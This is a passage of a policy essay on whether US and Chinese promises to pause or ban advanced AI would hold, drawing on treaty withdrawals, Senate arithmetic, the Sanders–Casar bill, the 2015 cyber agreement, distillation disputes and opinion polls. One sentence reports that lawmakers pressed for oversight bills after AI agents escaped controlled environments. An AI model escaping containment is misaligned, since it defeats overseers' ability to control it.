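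Koremenos (2019) replied that how long an agreement lasts does not show how seriously the parties took it. They may have planned for it to be short. The arms treaty START I, for instance, disappeared from the State Department's list after its term ended in 2009, even though both sides had made the cuts it required. By the same measure, a six-month AI pause would look very fragile even if both countries kept it. Most of the agreements in the data also dealt with routine business between governments, which a new president has little reason to revisit.

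Scholars disagree about whether a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement would last longer. The law professor Oona Hathaway expected presidents to find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement, because both houses of Congress had passed it. Others argue that the exit clause matters more than the form. In a random sample of agreements that Koremenos examined for a 2016 book, about 70% had withdrawal clauses, so a new president could often leave lawfully whatever the form.

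Treaties have also become rare. Nyarko counted 19 that the Senate approved during Obama's presidency in a draft of the paper, and 524 executive agreements from Obama's first term in the published version. Presidents seldom ask the Senate to consent to treaties, which is partly why asking it to consent to one on AI would be a strong signal.

### The promises that other governments remember

Foreign officials probably think less about these averages than about a handful of famous cases.

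| Commitment | Form | In effect for the United States | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Treaty, approved 88 to 2 | 1972–2002 | Bush gave six months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Treaty, approved 93 to 5 | 1988–2019 | Trump gave six months' notice |
| Open Skies Treaty | Treaty, approved in 1993 | 2002–2020 | Trump gave six months' notice |
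| New START | Treaty, approved 71 to 26 | 2011–2026 | It expired with no replacement |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 | Trump left twice |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2015–2018 | Trump left without notice |
| Biden's AI safety order | Domestic order, with no foreign party | 2023–2025 | Trump revoked it on his first day |

The ABM and INF treaties had no end date and the support of almost the whole Senate, but later presidents withdrew from both. Each treaty still lasted about three decades, compared with less than three years for the Iran deal, as Nyarko's results would suggest. These examples are all promises that ended, so they leave out those still in force.

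Washington had reasons for some of these exits. It accused Russia of building a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and its NATO allies supported the accusation. Bush argued that the ABM Treaty prevented him from defending the country against smaller states with missiles. New START permitted only one extension, which Biden and Putin had already used, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. A Chinese official could accept these reasons and still conclude that American commitments last only as long as presidents think they serve the country.

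The Iran deal is the closest of these cases to a temporary limit on a dangerous technology. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, many of which would expire after 10 to 15 years. In March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal made without Congress "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. One of his main complaints was a form of the stalling objection, that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then build a bomb.

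A notice period can delay a country's formal withdrawal from an agreement, but it doesn't ensure that the country keeps complying. Under the Paris Agreement, countries could not give notice until three years after it took effect, and withdrawal took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the United States remained a member until November 2020. By then his administration had long since abandoned the policies Obama had adopted to meet the American target. A similar rule in an AI agreement might keep the United States formally committed while officials stopped enforcing the limit.

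The Senate can also keep a commitment from taking effect. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1996, and China signed the same day. Three years later the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, when approval required 67. If a president signed a permanent ban on superintelligence and the Senate rejected it, China would have revealed how much it was willing to give up without receiving a binding promise in return.

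### What Beijing says about American reliability

Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou in September 2016. At the time, it was the best example of the two countries leading a global effort. In January 2017, three days before Trump took office, Xi said at Davos that all signatories should "stick to it instead of walking away from it". Less than five months later, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw.

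China never joined the INF Treaty, but the American withdrawal affected it directly. In April 2024 the United States deployed a launcher to the Philippines that could fire land-based missiles the treaty would have banned. Beijing has protested many times since. It had declined to join talks on limiting such missiles, and had built a great many of them while the treaty barred the United States from doing the same.

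China has an older grievance over American arms sales to Taiwan. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it intended to reduce these sales gradually, and China's foreign ministry regularly accuses it of breaking that promise. American officials reply that the intention depended on China's peaceful approach to Taiwan, and that a 1979 law requires the United States to help the island defend itself. Given this history, Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask what American law says before they accept a political commitment on AI.

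Beijing also complains of promises broken within a single presidency. In June 2025 its commerce ministry accused the Trump administration of undermining a three-week-old tariff truce. The administration had warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and restricted sales of chip design software. Trump had already accused China of violating the truce. The new chip restrictions of November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, gave Beijing another reason to complain. A pause that ended before Trump leaves office in January 2029 would not depend on his successor, but Chinese officials would still worry that Trump himself might break it.

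### Counting the votes

Democrats will control 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44 in the Congress that meets in January 2027, according to CBS News (2026). The 56 include two senators who only caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). A treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it even if all 56 members of the Democratic caucus did.

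Because the rule counts only senators who are present, Republicans could help the treaty pass without voting for it. If 16 of them stayed away and the other 28 voted no, the 56 Democratic votes would be exactly two thirds. This would require remarkable cooperation, but a senator who wanted a treaty without having to defend it might choose to be absent.

A congressional-executive agreement would be easier to approve than a treaty. Most bills need 60 votes to proceed in the Senate (BolNews, *Democrats win control of US Senate, flipping chamber from GOP*, 2026), so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and could pass the agreement there on their own. Imposing a domestic cap over Trump's veto would take two thirds of both houses, including at least 11 Republican senators and around 30 Republican representatives.

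Who is president could matter more than these numbers reflect. Reagan's INF Treaty won 93 votes, and Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia won all 95 cast. Obama's New START got 13 Republican votes, enough to pass, but Clinton's test ban got only four. The treaties differed in many ways, and Obama had a strong Democratic majority in the Senate. Still, Republican senators seem more willing to trust an arms agreement from a Republican president. If Trump wanted an AI treaty, he could probably get it through this Senate more easily than a Democrat could.

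### What members of Congress have proposed

The most ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

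According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the head of the department would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

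This pause is much broader than the one in the 2023 letter. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill would stop work on some models that the letter would have allowed. The bill's ban may also be broader than its name suggests, because superintelligence, according to the summary, would include AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies could argue that some models already on sale meet that definition.

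Sanders and Casar's pause has no end date. A president who liked it could prolong it for years by delaying the department's rules, while one who disliked it could end it sooner by quickly filling the department with people who would write weak rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on who is president, and that uncertainty would trouble a foreign government.

The bill would apply to American companies whether or not China did the same, and would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere. In KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar told NPR that domestic rules would show other countries that the United States was serious about a deal. He also said that American restraint would slow China down because Chinese models are trained on American ones. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*,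 he called for an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China" to accompany the pause.

Casar's first argument has some merit, since a country that gives something up before anyone asks is easier to believe than one that only talks. But a government that has already stopped has less to offer in exchange. Beijing could welcome the American pause, promise nothing and wait for it to end. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who spoke at the same event as Casar, scoffed at the idea of limiting America and expecting China to go along. The bill also relies on export controls, which Beijing would object to.

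Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the Democrats who introduced the bill with Casar, raised it again the day after the midterms. She wrote that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" had to include a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. The House bill went to the Oversight Committee. Ansari sits on two of its subcommittees but leads neither, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. In her post, she asked for limits at home and did not mention China or a treaty.

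Ansari and Casar don't speak for their whole party. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story from before the election, gave the bill long odds in the Republican Congress and described it as a sign of what progressive Democrats want. Other Democrats have sounded more like Trump. At a House hearing in June 2025, Ritchie Torres of New York said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be a superpower and "set the rules for the rest of the world", as MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* reported. The bill expires with the current Congress in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

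Some Republicans are worried as well. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that at the same hearing, Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said anybody who didn't feel urgency about the dangers was "not paying attention", and Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions that might limit what adversaries do with AI "at the extremes". Neither Johnson nor Moran called for a pause or a ban in these remarks, and Moulton seemed more interested in restricting how other countries used AI than in capping AI for everyone.

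In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory government testing of advanced AI. A year later, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight after agents had escaped controlled environments. These guardrails show that Republicans will vote to regulate AI companies in some ways, but a senator can support testing because it would make continued racing safer.

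Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says that AI has scrambled political alliances, and that Sanders attended a conference on it alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon. Bannon has influence with Republican voters but is not a senator. For now, it looks very unlikely that 11 Republican senators would vote for a permanent ban. Getting four to vote for a pause that also bound China looks difficult but more likely. A frightening AI incident could quickly change both estimates.

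### A ban that stays in force and a pause that runs out

If a president did win the Senate's consent to a permanent ban, the ban would have the advantage of continuing unless somebody ended it. A new president who was indifferent to it, or too busy to think about it, would leave it in place. The presidents who ended the ABM and INF treaties had to announce a withdrawal, defend it and accept the blame.

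A temporary pause, by contrast, ends unless both governments agree to continue it. New START expired in February 2026 without either side withdrawing. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the two sides had no agreement by then. A renewable pause on AI would run the same risk at every renewal, and either government could let it lapse while blaming the other for the terms.

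As an example with invented numbers, suppose each new president has a 30% chance of withdrawing from a permanent ban, and each yearly renewal of a pause has a 10% chance of failing. Over ten years with two changes of president, the ban would have a 49% chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7). The pause would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10), because its smaller risk would recur at each of ten renewals.

A pause that nobody intends to renew avoids both problems. Trump has a little over two years left, so a six-month pause could begin as late as July 2028 and end before he leaves office. To end by then, the two-year slowdown at the top of Amodei's range would have to begin by January 2027, which leaves almost no time to negotiate it. A longer pause would need the next president's cooperation, and China would have to judge whether it would last partly from polls for the 2028 election.

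A short pause is also easier to authorise, at least abroad, because the president could agree to it as a political commitment. At home, a law would bind the laboratories more firmly than a voluntary promise like the White House Accord. But the law would require 60 votes in the Senate, and debating it might take longer than the pause itself, which would last only a few months.

The handover between presidents might be dangerous. If both governments expected the next president to resume development, each would have reason to prepare in the final months by stockpiling chips or finishing designs. Each could then point to the other's preparations as proof of bad faith. Scheduling the pause to end well before an election, or to come up for renewal a year after a new president took office, would at least keep its end or renewal from coinciding with the handover.

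### What could hold a later president to the promise

Congress could write the limit into American law, in addition to any agreement with China. A president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress but can't repeal a law, and the Senate's 60-vote rule, which makes an AI law hard to pass, would also make it hard to repeal. Congress has also tried to restrict withdrawal from treaties, with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Lawmakers could restrict withdrawal from an AI agreement in the same way.

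Presidents have bypassed laws of this kind. Another law required the administration to warn Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. In 2020 the Trump administration gave notice without that warning, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A president can also decline to enforce a law. Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then postponed enforcement for the rest of the year. Beijing benefited from that decision, but it almost certainly saw that a president could also decline to enforce a cap on American laboratories.

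If a bill bound American companies whatever China did, senators would probably demand a clause that lifted the cap once the president found that China was cheating. A president who wanted to end the cap could make that finding on thin evidence. Congress could require evidence from inspectors whom both countries trusted, but that would give outsiders some say over when an American law applied.

Good verification reduces both sides' reliance on law. If China could see within days that American laboratories had restarted, a new president would gain little by leaving the agreement secretly. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, both governments said they would keep to the treaty's main limits, and each could still watch the other's missiles by satellite. The limits thus had some effect for three years after the inspections and data exchanges stopped.

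AI would be harder, because six months of warning may not be enough. Missiles take years to build in large numbers, but the American lead in AI models is only a matter of months. A laboratory that resumed work on the day a president gave notice might therefore change which country was ahead before the notice expired. To prevent this, a ban would need to stay fully binding, with inspectors still at work, until the notice period ended. Even then, the departing side could use the time to hire and prepare, much as the Soviet Union probably prepared its nuclear tests during the moratorium.

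Each country could also offer the other a benefit that it would lose by withdrawing. If China lifted its controls on critical minerals in return for an AI limit, and could restore them if the United States withdrew, a new president would have to weigh that loss before leaving. The trade truce seems to have lasted partly for this reason. But this arrangement would also give Beijing a threat to use in other disputes, and an American president might reject the deal to avoid depending on China. The United States could give China a similar reason to stay by easing chip controls on condition that the limit held.

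These devices matter less if keeping the promise is in the country's own interest. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty banned them, because his advisers thought the United States was safer without them. No later president reversed the decision. The United States also went more than thirty years after 1992 without a nuclear test explosion, even though the Senate rejected the test ban treaty. That restraint lasted about as long as the ABM and INF treaties. It was never entirely secure. Trump called for testing to resume in October 2025, though his energy secretary then said that no nuclear explosions were planned.

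The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons belongs with these cases. A ban on superintelligence would too if American presidents came to believe that building it would be disastrous for the United States whatever China did, because they would then have little wish to withdraw. As long as Trump describes the technology as almost completely good, a promise from him would not be backed by that belief, and a successor who shared his view would see only disadvantages in keeping it.

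Biden issued both his chip export controls and his AI safety order by executive action, so his successor could undo either. Trump revoked the order but kept most of the controls, because both presidents believed the controls served American interests.

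## Whether Washington would believe a Chinese commitment

Bessent's claim that China would not pause fits a common view in Washington that Beijing makes agreements and then ignores them. American officials often cite Xi's 2015 promise about hacking as evidence. A private company counted break-ins before and after that promise, so the American complaint doesn't rest only on official statements.

### The promise not to steal trade secrets

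Before 2015, Chinese hackers copied trade secrets from American companies on a very large scale. The Obama administration accepted that governments spy on one another for national security, but objected to spying that helped companies compete. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) limits this promise to theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage. The two sides also set up a hotline and a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue. The promise was a political commitment with no end date and no inspections.

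China was giving up more than the United States, which denied stealing secrets for its companies. Xi was also under pressure. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, says that Washington seemed ready to impose sanctions that would have overshadowed his visit, and that Beijing therefore sent a senior party official to negotiate.

The count of break-ins comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), by an American security company. FireEye followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for it. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 they broke into 262 networks, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the monthly figures, which fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. (FireEye charted the break-ins active in each month, so one that lasted half a year would presumably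 appear six times.)

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise. But the decline in spying began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several causes. Xi had been bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. Researchers had exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, and American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

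The figures are an imperfect test of compliance. FireEye could see only some networks, and it could have mistaken hackers who had learned to hide for hackers who had stopped. Its director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Fortune (2016) that it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for the state or had economic motives. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise. One group gathered data on navigation software that could have military or commercial uses, and the agreement did not prohibit governments from stealing it for military use.

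### The return of hacking by 2018

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was "not black and white", Reuters reported. According to Bloomberg, he had seen China's behaviour worsen over the previous year but blamed the Chinese government for only some of the hacking.

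The US Trade Representative's office was harsher that month. MeriTalk quotes its finding that China showed "no sign of ceasing" the theft, and FreightWaves' *USTR* reports that the office thought the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March. The office was also responsible for the tariffs these findings helped justify, so Joyce's mixed verdict probably deserves more weight.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have been moving the work from easily detected military units to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, so that the promise earned it diplomatic credit for a change it was already making. Alternatively, Beijing may have kept its word until worsening relations left it with little to gain. The early decline fits the first explanation. The second also has some support, because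 in 2015 Chinese hackers attacked American networks less but other countries' networks more, particularly in Southeast Asia. However, the second does not fit the timing neatly, because the hacking had apparently revived before the main American tariffs began in July 2018, although Washington had opened its trade investigation in August 2017.

Each explanation would give an American official considering a limit on AI a different reason to worry. If Beijing never meant to stop, a six-month pause could be a sham, as the stalling objection supposes. If it stopped only while relations were good, it might well keep a six-month pause, but a permanent ban would have to survive every later quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan.

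An AI agreement could also fail completely at a level of compliance that would make a hacking agreement a partial success. If Chinese hackers stole 90% fewer secrets, American companies would avoid most of their losses, but if nine of ten Chinese laboratories stopped work on superintelligence, the tenth could still build it.

Washington might also discover a violation too late. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking for commercial gain. They dated one theft, from the satellite navigation company Trimble, to the winter of 2015–16, a few months after Xi's promise. They did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so it may not have broken the agreement. But the public learned of it almost two years later, a delay much longer than the American lead in AI models.

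### What Xi said about the Spratly Islands

On the day of the cyber agreement, Xi also spoke about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China was turning reefs into artificial islands. China calls them the Nansha Islands, and several of its neighbours also claim them. According to the transcript published by Lawfare, Xi said that the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the remark in *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015). But the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official summary, *Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama of the US Jointly Meet* (2015), repeated the cyber promise and left out this remark. The White House's list of agreed points didn't include it either.

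By 2018, American officials said that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the islands, and they have cited Xi's remark as a broken promise ever since. Beijing replies that it has the right to defend its own territory, that the weapons are necessary defence facilities, and that the United States is the one militarising the sea, with its warships and patrol flights. In 2016 China's defence ministry compared its weapons there to a slingshot kept ready at home when somebody is swaggering outside the door.

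Xi's remark is weaker evidence of bad faith than the hacking, because he stated an intention, which can change, and never defined militarisation. Missiles on an artificial island are still hard to reconcile with what he said. If Beijing similarly said that it did not intend to build superintelligence, that would do little to reassure Washington, because Beijing could later say that a powerful model was necessary for defence or was not superintelligent.

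China also rejected a freeze on island-building that the United States and the Philippines suggested in August 2014, FireEye notes. At the time, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Taiwan each had an airstrip in the Spratlys and China had none, so a freeze would have locked in its rivals' advantage. A year later, China was building runways on three reefs.

### The dispute over distillation

The newest American complaint is the September accusation that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, made in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai made millions of requests through middlemen to get around rules that bar Chinese users. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate,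 but say these companies made it the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Saying that Beijing knew about distillation is a much weaker charge than saying that Beijing directed it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Beijing has also never publicly promised to prevent distillation. The 2015 agreement might cover distillation if it counted as theft by hacking and the government knowingly supported it, but the agencies did not claim that much. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that China breaks its promises.

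The Commerce Ministry denied the charge. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique and says American companies have distilled Chinese models too. The ministry's earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), said the accusations lacked any actual evidence. The ministry has a point that distillation is widespread, and Moonshot credits Kimi K3's performance to its own design changes. But Chinese developers publish their open models for others to use, while the American companies forbid the distillation they complain about. Pointing to American distillation of Chinese models therefore doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies evaded access rules.

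Still, the dispute gives Washington a reason to ask whether Beijing would restrain its own companies. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator which kinds of distillation are allowed. If Beijing set a rule and punished a company for breaking it, Washington would have some evidence that Beijing would also enforce a cap on AI.

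A pause agreement would also have to specify whether distillation was allowed. Without such a rule, Chinese companies could keep improving their models by training them on the outputs of American models already on the market, while American laboratories stopped advancing their own. Many Americans would consider this cheating, though Beijing could describe it as ordinary engineering.

### Promises that China kept

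On the day he made the cyber promise, Xi also agreed to ban almost all ivory imports and exports and to take steps to halt the trade within China. China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017. Conservation groups that visited formerly licensed shops the next year found that the shops had stopped selling ivory, though illegal sales continued elsewhere. China gave up little by accepting the ban, and investigators could check compliance by visiting shops, so the case is only mildly encouraging about whether China would keep a commitment on AI.

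A ban on CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, is a closer comparison. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty with no end date, required China to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2013. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had used the gas to make insulating foam. Beijing cracked down, and by 2019 the region's emissions had returned to about their earlier level. Foreigners had detected the violation without entering China, and the state had enforced a promise that companies broke. But the violation went on for about five years before the public knew about it, and an AI laboratory might need only a few months to do what a limit was meant to prevent.

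China has also kept its 1996 halt to nuclear testing, as far as the international monitoring network can confirm. In February 2026 an American official accused it of a small secret test in June 2020, which Beijing denied. The organisation that runs the network had recorded two very small tremors, too weak for it to determine their cause. Outsiders can therefore be confident that China has conducted no large tests since 1996, but they cannot rule out very small ones. With a limit on AI, they would need to know whether a training run small enough to hide could still be dangerous.

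### What outsiders can't see in China

American officials worry that a Chinese laboratory could look independent while secretly working for the state. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work. This influence could help enforce a cap, because Beijing could probably shut down a laboratory faster than Washington could, but it could also help Beijing restart one in secret.

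The boundary between civilian and military research is also hard to see. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the army to use civilian technology. The September advisory warned that better Chinese models could improve military and cyberattack capabilities, according to ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. The army may not need a laboratory's cooperation to use its model. In 2024, researchers from Chinese military institutes published work on a military tool based on Llama, an openly available American model.

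Foreigners also have few ways to investigate. In 2023 China broadened its counter-espionage law, and police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background checks on businesses. A Chinese engineer who knew about a secret training run would take an enormous risk by telling a foreign journalist. FireEye had a related problem identifying hackers, because soldiers, contractors, criminals and patriotic amateurs could all leave similar traces.

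American policy may be making Chinese AI harder to watch. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. A data centre operator in Europe or Southeast Asia might notice and report a huge training run, but an operator inside China would be unlikely to do so. The rule also limits how large a secret run could be, so Washington may think the loss of visibility is worth it.

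### Beijing's complaint about closed laboratories

Chinese officials can say much the same about American laboratories. Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which let CAISI test DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret and don't offer those models in China. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the Commerce Ministry complained about these geographic restrictions. The ministry also accused Washington of tying companies' commercial interests to national security by having security agencies issue the advisory.

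Beijing has reason to suspect ties between the AI laboratories and the American military. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Since Mythos, Chinese officials have also worried about American cyber tools they cannot examine.

The United States is easier to observe than China. American newspapers, court cases, congressional hearings and departing employees reveal a lot about the country's AI laboratories, and a Chinese analyst can read most of it. China's open weights reveal less than they seem to, because they show only what a company chose to release, not what it is training. But journalists could also miss a classified American project, so Beijing would be unwise to rely on leaks.

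### Whether the length of a promise matters

China's record gives little reason to think it keeps temporary commitments better than permanent ones. In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, it promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that it bought none of the extra amount. The pandemic was partly to blame. By contrast, China has largely kept its bans on ivory and CFC-11, which have no end date.

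These promises differed in whether outsiders could see a violation and in how much China had to sacrifice to comply. China did best when outsiders could check and it gave up little. Hacking, by contrast, was valuable to China and hard to trace. Visibility alone is not enough, since anyone could follow the trade deal's purchases in trade statistics and China still fell short. There are too few cases to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of sacrifice, and limits on AI would be a far greater sacrifice for China than giving up ivory.

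Hacking fell for about two years after the 2015 promise, but this does not establish that Washington could trust China with an unverified six-month pause. Part of the decline may have been better concealment, and a violation could easily have stayed secret until the pause was over. The ban on CFC-11 was lasting, so scientists had time to find the cheating and Beijing had time to correct it.

Given this record, Washington has reason to distrust any unverified limit on AI, temporary or permanent, but not to refuse every limit. If outsiders could detect a forbidden training run within weeks, Washington would depend much less on Beijing's honesty, though it would still need a way to respond before the Chinese laboratory finished the run.

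## Surveys, survey experiments and policy exercises

An American president who agreed to limit AI would have to defend the agreement to voters. Most Americans tell pollsters they want slower or more closely regulated development, and in some polls a majority supports a ban. But their answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are offered and what they are told about China.

### What Americans mean by a ban or a pause

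The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. For the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. It first described "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and gave reasons for and against developing it. Respondents were then asked for their views, and 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, while 16% wanted companies to carry on as normal or go faster.

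According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% consists of 30% of adults who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who said it should wait until somebody had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's press release described the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, which misdescribes the people who answered "never". Still, both groups would stop development today, and they would disagree only if scientists later found a safe way to proceed.

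The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 64% of those polled supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, while 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both stopping and continuing slowly, which suggests that many people agreed with whatever sounded cautious.

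On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels to choose between policies. The "ban" described in its *AI Toplines* (2026) would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research had proved such systems safe. This is nearly the same policy as the other poll's "pause", and both are conditional prohibitions. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

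The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the support for a ban mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated. That interpretation is probably right for a halt to all more powerful models. A ban on superintelligence alone might draw more support. 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they can control it, though that question presented no counterargument.

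In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. But the question covered both the bill's pause and its permanent ban, so voters who liked only one had to accept or reject both.

| Poll | Limit in the question | Alternative offered | Support |
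|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Several, including waiting until it is safe | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Develop it only once it is safe | Several, including never | 34% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Immediate pause" until AI is proven safe | None | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | "Ban" on more powerful AI until it is proven safe | No regulation | 63% |
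| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same "ban" | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | None | 68% |

None of these questions describes a pause with an end date, such as the 2023 letter's proposed six-month pause. The polls therefore provide little evidence about whether voters would prefer a short limit to a lasting one.

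Americans seem more comfortable with slowing AI than with stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found that they wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. People can want slower development and still support the technology. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked Americans the same question for 82 weeks, and average support for developing AI never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

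### When the question mentions China

Most survey questions about competition ask whether Americans would accept some disadvantage to restrain their own companies, and most people say they would. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

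Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* found that 80% of adults would keep safety and data rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup's partner in that survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to out-compete China, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish for tighter rules. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* similarly found that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters wanted careful development, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. However, "careful" was an easy answer to choose because it didn't commit respondents to a particular limit.

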